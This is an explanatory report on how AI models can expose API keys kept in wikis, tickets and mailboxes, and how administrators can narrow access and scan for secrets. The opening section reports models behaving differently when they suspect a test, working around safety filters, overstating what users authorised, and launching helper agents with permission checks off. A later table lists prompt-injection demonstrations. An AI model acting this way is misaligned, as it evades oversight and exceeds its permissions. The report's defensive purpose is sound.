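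The office could also be riskier than the test because the assistant already has permission to read the wiki page that contains the key, whereas the model in the sandbox had to cross a boundary to get a credential. A model that has learned to stay in its sandbox might still treat a key in a runbook as part of the instructions it was asked to follow.

The model may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic thinks makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In separate behavioural tests, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The 43 percent figure comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*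 (cheema, 2026), which criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the 3.1 percent figure for the effect of test awareness.

Records of ordinary work would be better evidence, and Anthropic has published a little. Monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. The model did these things to finish the user's task, and they occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A completion is a single model output, and an agent may produce hundreds in one job, so the rate per job could be considerably higher.

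Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. The conditions were unusual, since the models were running in misconfigured security tests without the safeguards of the released products.

A company can check which tools an agent has more easily than how it tends to behave. Whoever approves an agent should ask whether it can run commands or send requests with a key it chooses. If it can, it effectively has the permissions of every working key it can read.

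### Breaches in which thieves harvested stored keys

The attacks with planted instructions described so far are researchers' demonstrations or worked examples. Stored keys have been stolen from real companies, but in the best-documented cases the thieves got in without tricking an assistant and searched the material themselves, as the intruder at Cloudflare did in 2023.

The largest recent case began with Drift, a website chat product owned by the sales software firm Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases. Each connection relied on an OAuth token, a secret that lets one application act inside another without a password. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that a group they call UNC6395 obtained these tokens and used them to export large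 amounts of data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August 2025.

Larsen and colleagues, who investigate attacks for Google, believe that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the group searched it for Amazon Web Services keys, passwords, and tokens for the data storage company Snowflake. The thieves searched their own copy, so an alarm for suspicious search terms inside Salesforce would not have gone off. The group also deleted its export jobs to hide its activity, but the logs remained.

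Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports Larsen's count of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. It also quotes Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst, as saying that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the group access to the tokens of every organisation that used Drift.

Cloudflare was among the victims again. The 2023 intrusion began with credentials the company had failed to replace. This time it searched the stolen support cases, found 104 of its own API tokens, and replaced them all. It reported no suspicious use of the tokens.

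Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. According to Krebs on Security (2025), in its alert to customers at the time, Salesloft asked them to reconnect the two applications but did not mention that anyone had stolen the tokens. A customer who reconnected them would have cut off the thieves' access to Salesforce without learning that any keys in the support cases also needed replacing. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also used Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

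The breach shows that a company's stored keys could also leak through the assistant's maker, a risk that a review of the assistant's behaviour would miss. A connector has its own credentials, which the maker often stores. Someone who steals them can read the connected application directly, however well the model resists planted instructions.

Thieves do look for keys in wikis and support cases, and researchers have shown that an assistant can be made to reveal them. The evidence that criminals have used assistants to steal keys is much weaker, partly because victims of the Slack or Rovo attacks would have seen few signs of them.

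### The routes compared

| Case | Who gave the instruction | Where the key lay | How it left | What the victim did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RovoBlast (demonstration) | An outsider, through a link | Confluence page | Request to the attacker's server | Clicked the link |
| Slack AI (demonstration) | Someone with an account in the workspace, through a public channel | Private Slack channel | Address of a link in the answer | Asked for the key and clicked the link |
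| AgentFlayer (demonstration) | An outsider, through a shared document | Google Drive | Address of an image in the answer | Asked for a summary |
| Atlassian's MCP server (demonstration with internal data) | An outsider, through a support ticket | Internal data the engineer could read | Text written into the same ticket | Asked the assistant to deal with the ticket |
| Confluence with Zendesk (worked example) | A customer, through a support ticket | Confluence page | Reply to the customer | Asked the assistant to deal with the ticket |
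| Copilot in SharePoint (security test at a client) | An intruder using an employee's account | Text file on a SharePoint site | Answer on the intruder's screen | Nothing |
| Pasted answer (no documented case) | The employee, with an ordinary question | Any page the assistant can read | Copy and paste | Pasted the answer outside the company |
| Agent that uses a key (sandbox test) | Nobody | Outside the sandbox | It need not leave; the agent uses it | Gave the agent a task |
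| Salesloft Drift (real breach) | Thieves, who queried Salesforce directly | Support cases and other Salesforce records | Bulk export with stolen tokens | Had connected Drift to Salesforce |

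## Check and narrow what the assistant can read

An assistant cannot leak a key that it cannot read. An administrator can measure and reduce what the assistant can read for a given user across all its connectors, but some of the settings that limit access leave more content readable than their names suggest.

### Why open pages are easier to find now

Many wiki pages are open to all staff because their authors never restricted them. This used to do little harm. Someone in marketing had permission to open the payments setup page, but had to know it existed or guess the right search words and read through the results. Now the same person can ask an assistant how the company takes card payments and may get the page's contents in the answer, including the key. Atlassian advertises this convenience in *Turn knowledge in Google Drive and Microsoft SharePoint into connected context*, telling customers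 that staff should not need to remember which document, site or folder holds an answer.

According to Atlassian's *How Teamwork Graph connector permissions are kept in sync*, when somebody adds an unrestricted document to Confluence, Google Drive or SharePoint, everyone who uses Rovo on the site can find it in Search, and anyone on the site can reach it through Rovo's chat and agents. The same happens when somebody lifts the restrictions on a private document. (The Teamwork Graph is Atlassian's store of content from its own and connected applications.)

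Microsoft's customers had this problem before chat assistants existed. Office 365 IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) says that Delve, an earlier Microsoft app, was remarkably good at surfacing sensitive documents, and that Copilot is even better. It blames careless permissions, usually on whole sites, rather than the software. That is fair, but a company can't easily fix years of careless permissions when it doesn't know which pages matter. *Team US '26*, a post by Nat, an Atlassian product marketing manager, describes the usual situation. A company with thousands of Confluence pages knows that someone has put API keys in them, but not where.

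### What narrowing achieves in an invented company

Suppose a company's wiki contains 120 live API keys, each on a different page and spread evenly across the wiki. An employee who can read 70 percent of the pages can reach 84 of the keys (0.70 × 120), and so can the assistant when it works for that employee. If the company tightens permissions until the employee can read only 25 percent of the pages, both can reach only 30.

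An attacker who got one click on a link like RovoBlast's would then get 30 keys instead of 84, but may need only one. To bring the expected number down to one, the company would have to limit the employee to about 333 pages, which is too few for many jobs. Narrowing access also helps less against an attacker who reaches several people. If four departments could each read a different quarter of the wiki, one click in each department would expose all 120 keys.

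Real keys tend to cluster in engineering documentation rather than spread evenly across the wiki. Suppose 100 of the keys are on 6,000 engineering pages and the other 20 are spread over the remaining 34,000 pages. An engineer who can read 10,000 pages, including all the engineering ones, can reach about 102 keys. A salesperson who can read 10,000 pages, none of them about engineering, can reach about six. Both can read 25 percent of the wiki, so a company that measures only the share of open pages would rate them as equally exposed. It should measure reach separately for each kind of job, and count the reachable keys wherever it knows their locations.

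### List the connectors

In Rovo, the list is under Connectors in Atlassian Administration. According to Atlassian's *Manage connector details*, it has "added" connectors, which an administrator sets up, and "included" connectors, which Atlassian provides. Rovo can use tools from an included connector without anyone setting it up, but each user must sign in to the other application before a tool runs. Someone who checks only the added connectors could wrongly conclude that Rovo has no access to an application.

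The administrator should then record whether Rovo indexes each application's content or fetches it live. *Teamwork Graph connector types* lists the following types, with Atlassian's own rating of how well search works for each.

| Connector type | What Rovo indexes | Examples | Needs an administrator | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synced, organisation level | All content in the workspace | SharePoint, Google Drive | Yes | Highest |
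| Synced, user level | What each person can access, once that person connects an account | Google Drive | No; on by default | High |
| Direct | Nothing; Rovo queries the application live | Outlook Mail, Gmail, Slack | Yes | Medium |
| Smart Link | Links that the user has seen in Atlassian's applications | Figma, Dropbox, Salesforce | No | Low |

Atlassian lists Slack as a live application here, but elsewhere it has described Rovo as indexing most or all of Slack's content. A company's own connector settings are a better guide than either description.

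Administrators have to ask Atlassian's support staff to turn off Smart Link connectors. A separate setting called "Linked objects" lets Rovo index an item in another application when a Confluence page or Jira ticket links to it and someone has connected an account. The setting applies to the whole organisation, so an administrator who reviews the connectors one by one may miss it.

Connectors from other developers need closer inspection because they may show users data they don't have permission to see. According to Atlassian's *Evaluate third-party connectors in the Teamwork Graph*, developers can declare whether their connector copies the source application's permissions. If it doesn't, every user in the Atlassian workspace can see all the data it imports, including any keys in private files. Atlassian does not verify these declarations, and some developers make none. Some connectors also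 fail to pass on deletions, so a key deleted from the source can remain in Atlassian's copy until an administrator disconnects the connector.

The connector's own permissions need checking too. *Security concerns regarding Rovo Outlook Connector* (김도형, 2026) describes a client whose security team blocked the connector because its setup asked for permission to read every mailbox in the organisation, including those of HR and finance. An Atlassian partner replied on the forum that the documentation offered no narrower option, but the client could limit the connector to certain mailboxes through Microsoft's settings. Even with the wider permission, Rovo is supposed to show users only mail they sent or received. The wider permission matters if someone steals the connector's credentials, as thieves did with Drift's.

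Assistants from other companies can also read the wiki through Atlassian's MCP server. An administrator can block them with a data security policy, but Atlassian enforces these policies only for programs that sign in through OAuth, not for those that use an API token.

### Sign in as an ordinary employee

The list shows what Rovo could read, but a test is needed to see what it finds for a particular person. An administrator's account is a poor choice for the test because it can probably open much more than a colleague's. The test account should belong to the same groups as a new employee in the job under review and connect to the same applications. Atlassian's *Rovo data, privacy, and usage guidelines* explains, for example, that users see no Google Drive results until they have connected their Google account.

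The tester also needs some pages that are known to contain secrets, and engineers can usually name a few. The best test is to ask the assistant about them as a colleague would, for instance how to set up the payments test environment, and then to search for words such as "password" and "token", as an intruder would. If the answer cites the page, the assistant can read it, even if the key doesn't appear in the answer. A refusal is weak evidence that the page is inaccessible, because the model may answer the same request when it is worded differently. An ordinary search from the same account is a useful second check, since it lists pages regardless of whether the model answers.

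A test that prints a live key creates another copy of it, and Atlassian keeps Rovo chat prompts and answers for 30 days. The tester can instead put a made-up phrase on a page with the same permissions as the one holding the key, then ask the assistant for that phrase.

Testing from one account is not enough. In the invented company, a test as a salesperson would make the problem look small, while a test as an engineer would find most of the keys. A support account is also worth testing, because support staff can read internal pages and regularly receive text from strangers.

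### What Rovo's blocklist leaves open

When an administrator connects Google Drive or SharePoint for the whole organisation, Rovo by default indexes the entire workspace. It also monitors permission changes, so if an employee restricts a file that was open to everyone, Rovo should stop showing it to people without access. Asking Rovo for the file again afterwards is a useful check, particularly if the file contained a key.

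An administrator can keep part of the workspace out of the index with the lists described in Atlassian's *Manage blocklist and allowlist*. A blocklist names places to leave out, while an allowlist names the only places to include. If a place falls under both, the blocklist takes precedence. The lists accept shared drives in Google Drive and sites or subsites in SharePoint, up to 50 entries per connector. They don't accept individual files or folders, or anyone's personal "My Drive". Rovo doesn't check that the addresses are correct. A SharePoint site's address in the browser sometimes ends in a page name, which the administrator must delete first. An administrator who forgets could believe that the site is blocked when it isn't.

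Rovo applies the blocklist only when it builds its index. The blocklist does not apply when Rovo's chat fetches a file at runtime, so SharePoint still returns a file from a blocked site if the user has permission to open it. Atlassian therefore tells administrators to control runtime access through permissions in the connected application. Administrators can also switch off a connector's included tools, for one connector or for the whole organisation. A tester can check the result by giving Rovo the address of a harmless file on a blocked site and asking for a summary.

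Rovo's browser extension can also bypass the index. If the user has turned on "Use current tab as context", the extension can read the page in the active tab when the user asks about it, even a runbook that has been removed from the index.

Atlassian has added finer indexing filters that let administrators limit which groups' personal drives Rovo indexes, or include only content created or changed after a chosen date. A date limit can help protect stored keys because old documents often contain credentials that nobody remembers. But it also excludes old documentation that staff still use, and Rovo can still index a key in an old document that someone has edited recently.

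For SharePoint and OneDrive, Rovo can also skip files with particular sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", which Microsoft's software attaches to documents. Donthini (2026), in *Rovo Enhances SharePoint & OneDrive Connector with Sensitivity Label Blocking*, explains that this has an advantage over a site blocklist because the label stays with a confidential file when someone moves it from a blocked site to an open one. According to the post, files already in the index will disappear from search "immediately", but it also states that changes take effect at the next full scan, which happens monthly and can take up to two weeks for a large organisation. Given this inconsistency, an administrator trying to hide a live key should assume the slower timetable.

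Labels work better for legal and financial documents than for API keys. In one of Donthini's examples, an engineering onboarding guide is labelled "General". The guide would stay in Rovo, along with any credentials it contained, while the confidential files would be excluded. A label protects a key only if someone realised the document was sensitive, and an employee who realised that might have left the key out.

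None of these lists covers Confluence pages in Atlassian's cloud, although the key in the RovoBlast demonstration was on such a page. Atlassian's *Power teamwork with AI built responsibly* states that customers can opt out of AI features only for whole applications. Companies that run Confluence on their own servers can use an allowlist, described in Atlassian's *Supercharge Rovo with Data Center knowledge*, to choose which spaces (sections of the wiki, often belonging to one team) Rovo may index. In the cloud, the main way to keep Rovo from reading a page for a particular employee is to stop that employee from reading it. The restriction has to cover everything attached to the page, since Atlassian's *Confluence* connector listing shows that Rovo also indexes comments, attachments, whiteboards and databases.

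Atlassian's security product Guard Premium inspects the content itself. Nat describes rules that stop connectors from importing certain kinds of data, and rules for Rovo's chat that block a message or redact the confidential part. In one example, an employee pastes Amazon Web Services credentials into the chat and the software catches them before they reach a language model. Such rules could protect keys on unlabelled pages, but only if the software recognises the keys.

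### Why switching Rovo off in one application may not be enough

Atlassian's *Rovo FAQs* says Atlassian will email customers when it adds Rovo to their subscription. Rovo is on by default, so an administrator who doesn't want it has to block it in each application.

To turn off Rovo's chat and AI-powered search in Jira, an administrator must block Rovo in every Jira product on the site, including Jira Service Management, Jira Product Discovery and Assets. According to Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access*, blocking it in one product disables only the features specific to that product. Chat and search remain available as long as any other Jira product on the site still has Rovo.

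More important for a key on a wiki page, Rovo can use data from every application on a site if AI is active in any of them. If an administrator blocks Rovo in Confluence but leaves it on in Jira, employees can't use it in the wiki, but they can presumably still ask it about the wiki's contents from Jira. The setting controls where people can use Rovo, although its name could easily suggest that it controls what Rovo reads.

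Turning AI off everywhere disables chat and agents, which the published attacks on Rovo needed. The basic Rovo Search cannot be disabled, so an intruder with an employee's account could still use it to look for keys.

Tingström (2026), in *Rovo blocked but still working*, reports that Rovo kept answering questions from her company's tickets after she had blocked every application. The "Ask Rovo" button disappeared only after she had also turned off everything in Rovo's settings and in the permissions for the MCP server. Another forum member doubted that those settings were responsible and suspected that changing them had made the earlier block take effect. Her report is a good reason to repeat the employee test after every change, though a single unexplained case is not evidence of a general fault.

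Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access for Enterprise* describes new settings, still replacing the old ones, that let administrators on the Enterprise plan turn off default access and then allow particular applications and user groups. To get access, a user must belong to an allowed group and be using an allowed application. This suits a trial with a small team, or a company that wants to finish cleaning up its permissions before everyone gets the assistant.

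### Site restrictions, labels and data loss rules in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot finds SharePoint files by querying Microsoft Search. When an administrator turns on the Restricted Content Discovery setting for a site, Search leaves that site's files out of the results it returns to Copilot, so their text doesn't reach the model by that route (Office 365 IT Pros, *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover*, 2026).

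The setting doesn't change permissions, so anyone who could open the files before still can. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* lists other limits. The setting doesn't apply to OneDrive, to searches that start within the site, or to requests about a document the user already has open, such as "summarize the current document" in Word. On a site with more than 500,000 items, a change can take over a week to reach Copilot. Microsoft also warns that hiding too many sites makes Copilot's answers incomplete or inaccurate.

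Until the summer of 2026, files that a user had recently viewed, edited or shared were exempt. This was a problem for stored keys, because an engineer who had just used a runbook could still retrieve it through Copilot. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that such files would no longer appear in Copilot or in search. Office 365 IT Pros welcomed the change but called the old behaviour a corner case and expected no dramatic effect.

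With an older setting, Restricted SharePoint Search, the administrator instead picks the sites that Copilot and company-wide search may use, and the rest are excluded. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes it as a way to gain time for reviewing permissions. The list holds at most 100 sites, and much content outside it stays available: the user's email, chats and OneDrive files, files that colleagues shared directly, files the user has viewed or edited, and content from sites the user visits often. For an engineer, those exceptions could well include the pages with keys.

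Administrators can also block Copilot from processing items with a given sensitivity label by naming the label in a data loss prevention rule, a policy meant to stop sensitive information from being shared inappropriately. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with an email labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

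According to the same article, customers told Microsoft on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was using labelled emails despite such rules. Microsoft traced the problem to a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know how long the error had existed before customers noticed it. Office 365 IT Pros points out that checking the Sent Items folder before release looks like an easy test.

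Microsoft told the BBC, in a statement carried by Ada Derana, that the error gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That addresses the worry that colleagues could read each other's mail, but the rule was meant to keep some of a user's own material away from the assistant. An engineer who emails a key to a colleague is authorised to read that email, so mailbox permissions wouldn't have stopped Copilot from finding the key if planted instructions had made it search the engineer's mail. The label was meant to block that, but it would have failed during those weeks.

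Microsoft is also working on a rule that would stop Copilot from processing email from outside senders, which would block one of the easiest ways to deliver planted instructions. The rule entered public preview in June 2026, but in November Microsoft moved the start of general release to June 2027.

### Choosing what to cut

Every restriction on what the assistant can read makes it less useful to someone, so the choice of restriction depends on where the keys are and who needs the material around them.

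| Choice | What can still expose a key | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a connector | Copies in applications that remain connected | Staff search that application separately, and answers can't draw on it |
| Exclude a site | Live fetches, open documents and searches within the site, depending on the product | Incomplete answers on that site's subjects |
| Tighten page permissions | Accounts that keep access | Page owners spend time deciding who needs access, and some colleagues have to ask for it |
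| Limit user groups | Accounts in the groups that keep the assistant | Everyone else loses chat and agents |

Removing a connector is the quickest choice when few people use it. But in the invented company, all 120 keys are on the wiki, so removing Google Drive would not affect the employee's 84 keys. This might still be worthwhile if outsiders can share documents into Drive, because removing it would eliminate a source of planted instructions.

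An administrator who removes Rovo's organisation-level connector for Google Drive should also check the setting "Allow per-user indexing". The user-level connector is on by default and runs whenever the organisation-level one is absent, so Rovo may keep indexing files for each person who has connected an account. Turning the setting off leaves Google Drive with only a Smart Link connector, which has the poorest search quality of any connector type. Atlassian deletes a disconnected application's indexed content within 30 days, except for GitHub, where the customer must also uninstall the GitHub for Jira app.

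Excluding a site is a good temporary measure because an administrator can do it without asking hundreds of page owners. Microsoft recommends using Restricted Content Discovery on selected high-risk sites while the company corrects their permissions. The administrator can then remove the exclusion so that staff can get answers from those sites again. If the company leaves it in place indefinitely, Copilot's users keep getting less complete answers, and the files remain open to anyone who goes to the site.

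Restricting page permissions takes the most work, but the restrictions apply to indexed content, live fetches and people searching by hand. It makes sense to start with spaces that are open to all staff and contain setup guides or runbooks. The owner of each space can replace the all-staff group with the teams that use the space, and the administrator can then repeat the test from an ordinary account. For SharePoint, Microsoft's data access governance reports help identify the sites that need attention.

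The on-call group should have access to runbooks before the all-staff group loses it. Otherwise, if a payment system fails at night, the engineer on call may not be able to open the instructions, and the restriction will have made the failure worse. The assistant will still be able to read any keys in those runbooks when it works for someone in the on-call group. Restricting access further to prevent this would lock out the people who need the instructions.

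## Find the keys stored in documentation

A company can look for keys in its runbooks and setup guides by running a secret scanner, software that searches text for strings that look like secrets, on the whole wiki. The scanner will miss some keys and flag many harmless strings.

### How a scanner recognises a secret

Many services issue keys in a fixed format. Stripe's test keys start with "sk_test_", and many Amazon access key IDs start with "AKIA". A scanner finds these with regular expressions, patterns that describe which characters may appear in which order. According to GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI*, this method works well when the provider sets a strict format but produces many false matches with ordinary passwords.

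One clue for finding keys without a known format is randomness, because software generates most keys, whereas people tend to choose words. Scanners usually measure randomness as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. A random 32-character key of letters and digits scores about 4.5 bits per character, and a string of 32 identical letters scores 0. But tickets are full of harmless strings that also look random, such as build numbers and the identifiers that version control systems give to each change.

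The text around a string can help show whether it is a real secret or a placeholder. "Password:" in front of a string suggests a secret, while "your_dummy_key" is obviously a placeholder. Newer scanners use a language model to judge from the surrounding text whether each suspicious string is a real secret. GitHub's first version did reasonably well on the company's own test cases but failed badly in some customers' repositories, which contained unfamiliar file types and structures. After GitHub improved its prompts, models and test cases, false alarms fell by 94 percent in some cases, with very few real passwords lost. These results are for code, and a model could also make mistakes on a wiki page full of tables and pasted chat, so a company should test a scanner on its own pages before relying on it.

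Some scanners also check whether a key is live. GitHub's *How we accelerated Secret Protection engineering with Copilot* describes testing the key against an unobtrusive part of the service it belongs to. If the service accepts the key, it is live. A rejected key may still work elsewhere, since the owner may have restricted it to requests from the company's own servers. The check uses the key, so it can appear in the service's logs and would set off the alarm on a decoy key.

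### How accurate scanners are on tickets and documents

Precision is the share of a scanner's alerts that are real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets it finds. The most useful measurements for tickets come from Ahmed and colleagues, who ran 761 patterns over public GitHub issue reports, labelled the 54,148 matches by hand, and judged 5,881 to be real secrets. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) added results for TruffleHog and Gitleaks, two widely used scanners.

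| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns and randomness | 11% | 98% |
| Patterns, randomness, keywords and hand-written rules | 13% | 69% |
| Gitleaks | 49% | 90% |
| TruffleHog | 55% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, given a few examples | 70% | 93% |
| CodeBERT, a small model trained on labelled reports | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen-7B, a larger model trained on labelled reports | 95% | 94% |

The keywords and rules weren't worth using, because they barely improved precision and missed almost 30 percent of the secrets that the simpler method had found. Even the small trained model had higher precision than GPT-4o, though GPT-4o is an old model by now. A company can run a model that small on its own computers without sending its wiki to anyone.

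The trained models' results were weaker outside the benchmark. On 1,489 issue reports from 178 other public projects, the trained model found 26 of 30 secrets and raised 25 false alarms, for 51 percent precision and 87 percent recall. Precision dropped partly because secrets are rare in these reports. On the benchmark, CodeBERT wrongly flagged about 0.9 percent of the harmless strings. At that rate, it would have raised about 13 false alarms here, and precision would still have fallen to about 66 percent. Most wiki pages contain no secrets either, so a buyer should expect precision closer to 51 percent than to 92. Because the sample contained only 30 secrets, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 95 percent.

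Plain passwords are harder to find than API keys because they may look like ordinary words. *What's Your Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) gives the example of "Butterfly", which is a password in a sentence about logging in but refers to the insect in most other sentences. Measuring randomness doesn't help, because "Butterfly" scores about 2.9 bits per character and the harmless word "documents" about 3.2, so any threshold low enough to catch "Butterfly" would also flag "documents".

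Gupta, who works for the security company SpecterOps, built a scanner called DeepPass2 for such passwords. It first removes the keys that can be found by pattern matching, then uses a small trained model to look for passwords in the rest, and has a larger language model check the results. In tests on passages of a few hundred words, the small model found about 90 percent of the passwords, and a large language model alone found 85 percent. But language models wrote the passages, and Gupta notes that nobody has yet confirmed the figures on real documents.

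Even people sometimes disagree about what counts as a secret. Ahmed and colleagues describe a settings file for the program Airflow in which the password is "airflow". The people labelling the data marked it as a secret, but the model classified it as a harmless default, even though an intruder would try it.

### How common secrets are in wikis, tickets and chat

The most prominent figures come from GitGuardian, which sells secret scanners and so benefits when companies worry about stored keys. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 28 percent of incidents in 2025 were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, while 68 percent were only in code and 4 percent were in both. Because so few incidents were in both, a company that already scans its code still has good reason to scan its wiki.

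The 28 percent is a share of incidents, so a company can't use it to estimate how many of its pages contain keys. The incidents appear to come from GitGuardian's customers, but the report doesn't give the number of customers or incidents. The percentage also depends on what those customers chose to scan. A customer that connected only a code repository would add nothing to the 28 percent, even if its wiki contained many keys.

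GitGuardian rated 56.7 percent of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7 percent of those in code. The report's summary describes incidents outside code as "13% more likely" to be critical, but the gap is 13 percentage points, which makes them about 30 percent more likely. GitGuardian suggests that people share these secrets during urgent repairs, while code reviews catch many serious leaks early. That is plausible, but GitGuardian's own risk model takes location into account, so the scoring may explain part of the difference.

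Academic researchers can rarely read private wikis, and none seem to have published a measurement of the secrets in them. The nearest figure is the 30 secrets in 1,489 public issue reports, or about 2 percent. The larger collection by Ahmed and colleagues can't provide a rate, because they searched for reports containing words like "key" and "token". In that collection, about 32 percent of the leaks were in bug reports, 39 percent in unlabelled or miscellaneous reports, and only about 21 percent in reports labelled as security matters. A company that scanned only its security tickets could therefore miss most of the keys.

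### Scan new edits and old pages

Atlassian Guard can scan Confluence and Jira as well as filter Rovo's chat and imports, but scanning requires the Premium plan. According to Atlassian's *What sensitive data is detected?*, Guard looks for credentials, financial data, identity data and any patterns the company adds. It scans a Confluence page when somebody publishes or updates it, and a Jira ticket when somebody creates or updates it. The alert identifies the page and the person who edited it.

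When someone edits a Confluence page, Guard scans the whole page body, including old text. In Jira, it scans only the fields that changed, so it misses an old key in a ticket's description when a colleague corrects the title. Scans triggered by edits never reach pages that nobody edits, and the keys on those pages may well still work. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found working on public GitHub in 2022, and more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026.

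Guard Premium now offers a full-site scan for existing content. Atlassian's *Secure your organization with data visibility and classification at scale* announced the scan in April 2026, along with 60 new detections, including some for generic tokens and API keys. The scan was then in early access, and Atlassian planned to make it generally available in June.

The full-site scan runs every detection, including those the administrator has switched off for daily alerts. Atlassian's *What is a content scan?* advises administrators to create and test custom patterns first. This matters if the company issues keys in its own format, because Atlassian's *Start a content scan of your data at rest* gives a limit of three scans every 90 days, including short trials on one site. The same page estimates that a scan takes hours to days, while Atlassian's *What to expect from a content scan* says days to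 weeks.

Scanning a wiki can return an overwhelming number of results. In Atlassian's *Your AI strategy is only as good as your data security foundation*, a manager at Synchrony Financial reports that a full-site scan found "thousands of detections that could be a violation". The article is promotional, and the count covers all kinds of sensitive data, so it doesn't show how many were keys.

A full-site scan covers only what was on the site when the scan began. Administrators should therefore turn on scanning of new edits before starting a full-site scan, or both could miss a key that somebody adds while a long scan is running.

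### Check the places Guard leaves out

| Where the key is | Scan after an edit | Full-site scan |
|---|---|---|
| Page text and comments | Yes | Yes |
| Text fields in Jira tickets | Only fields that changed | Yes |
| Archived pages and the trash | No, unless somebody edits them | Yes |
| Earlier versions of a page | No | Apparently not |
| Attached files and screenshots | New uploads only, in early access | Apparently not |
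| Whiteboards and databases | No | No |

Rovo indexes attachments, whiteboards and databases, so the assistant may be able to read keys in places that Guard doesn't scan for them. The assistant may therefore still find keys even when a Guard scan finds none.

When an engineer deletes a key from a page, Confluence keeps the earlier version in the page history, where colleagues may still be able to open it. Atlassian describes the full-site scan as covering a site's "current content", which suggests that it skips earlier versions. A scanner that can read old versions through Confluence's API would cover them. Without one, the company can at least check the history of setup guides and runbooks by hand.

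Screenshots and log files often arrive as attachments. A newer Japanese edition of Atlassian's help page, *検出される機密データ*, describes an early access feature that scans newly uploaded files and reads the text in images. It skips files over 5 MB, compressed files and images inside PDFs. Developers often compress large logs before attaching them to a ticket, so the feature would miss some of the files most likely to contain a key. Other products may cover more. GitGuardian's *Attachment scanning now covers all Jira and Confluence variants!* (2026) announced attachment scanning for both the cloud and self-hosted versions of Jira and Confluence.

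Guard also can't scan some very large tickets, including those with more than 64 KB in one formatted text field or too many comments. Atlassian says this affects only a very small proportion of tickets. But tickets get that long when people paste in logs and discuss a failure for weeks, so the ones Guard skips are worth checking for keys.

An administrator can test a scanner's coverage by putting a different fake key, in the format of a real one, in each kind of place, such as a comment, an old page version, a screenshot and a whiteboard. Any fake keys missing from the results show which places the scanner doesn't cover. The fake keys should be new, because Guard deliberately ignores well-known sample data.

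After scanning the wiki and tickets, the company should scan the drives and mailboxes the assistant can read. Guard's rules for connectors, an early access feature, can keep a key out of Rovo's index but leave it in the original file, where an intruder or a runtime fetch can still reach it. Rovo queries Outlook and Gmail live, so there is no import to scan. The company needs a scanner with its own access to those applications, and should settle the privacy questions before it lets one read employees' mail.

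With help, people who write tickets can also catch keys before posting them. Rahman and colleagues built a browser extension that highlights likely secrets as someone writes an issue report. They asked 50 people to check reports for secrets before submitting them, half with the extension and half without. Without it, 66 percent of the participants submitted at least one secret they had overlooked. The extension flagged the secrets they had missed.

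### Sort 255 alerts to find 102 keys

Suppose the invented company, whose wiki contains 120 live API keys, uses a scanner with 85 percent recall and 40 percent precision. The scanner finds 102 keys (0.85 × 120) and misses 18. Only 40 percent of its alerts are real, so it raises 255 alerts (102 ÷ 0.40), of which 153 are false. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, one person needs about 43 hours to check them all.

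Finding the stored keys is worth the time. Tightening permissions reduced the number of keys an employee could reach from 84 to 30. If the company instead replaced the 102 keys the scanner found, an employee who could read 70 percent of the pages would reach only about 13 working keys. Doing both would leave four or five within reach.

A more sensitive setting might find 95 percent of the keys with 10 percent precision. It would find 12 more keys but raise 1,140 alerts in total, which would take 190 hours to check. Each additional key would take about 12 hours of checking, compared with 25 minutes for each of the first 102. The company could use the sensitive setting only on its engineering pages, where most keys are likely to be.

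It is tempting to begin with the keys that a live check confirms and ignore the rest. GitGuardian calculates that this would miss 46 percent of critical secrets, because many services have no automatic check and passwords usually can't be tested that way. GitGuardian sells a risk score as the alternative, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is sound. It also estimates that about 10 percent of working secrets are inherently low-risk, such as keys to test systems. A better order takes into account what the key opens and how many people can read the page, as in these examples:

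| Alert | Result of live check | Who can read the page | When to deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key to the live payments account | Works | All staff | First |
| Password for the customer database | No check available | All engineers | Next, after asking the database's owner |
| Key to a test system with invented data | Works | All staff | Later |
| Key to a service the company no longer uses | Rejected | One team | Last |

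Alerts about the same key are best grouped together, because replacing the key deals with all of them and whoever replaces it needs to know everywhere it appears. Keys are often copied to several places. GitGuardian studied computers whose secrets were stolen in a 2025 attack and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

Guard's scan results help identify a key's owner. According to Atlassian's *Review your content scan results*, the results file lists the type of secret, its location, who created the page and who last edited it. The last editor may only have corrected a typo, so the page history is a better guide to who added the key.

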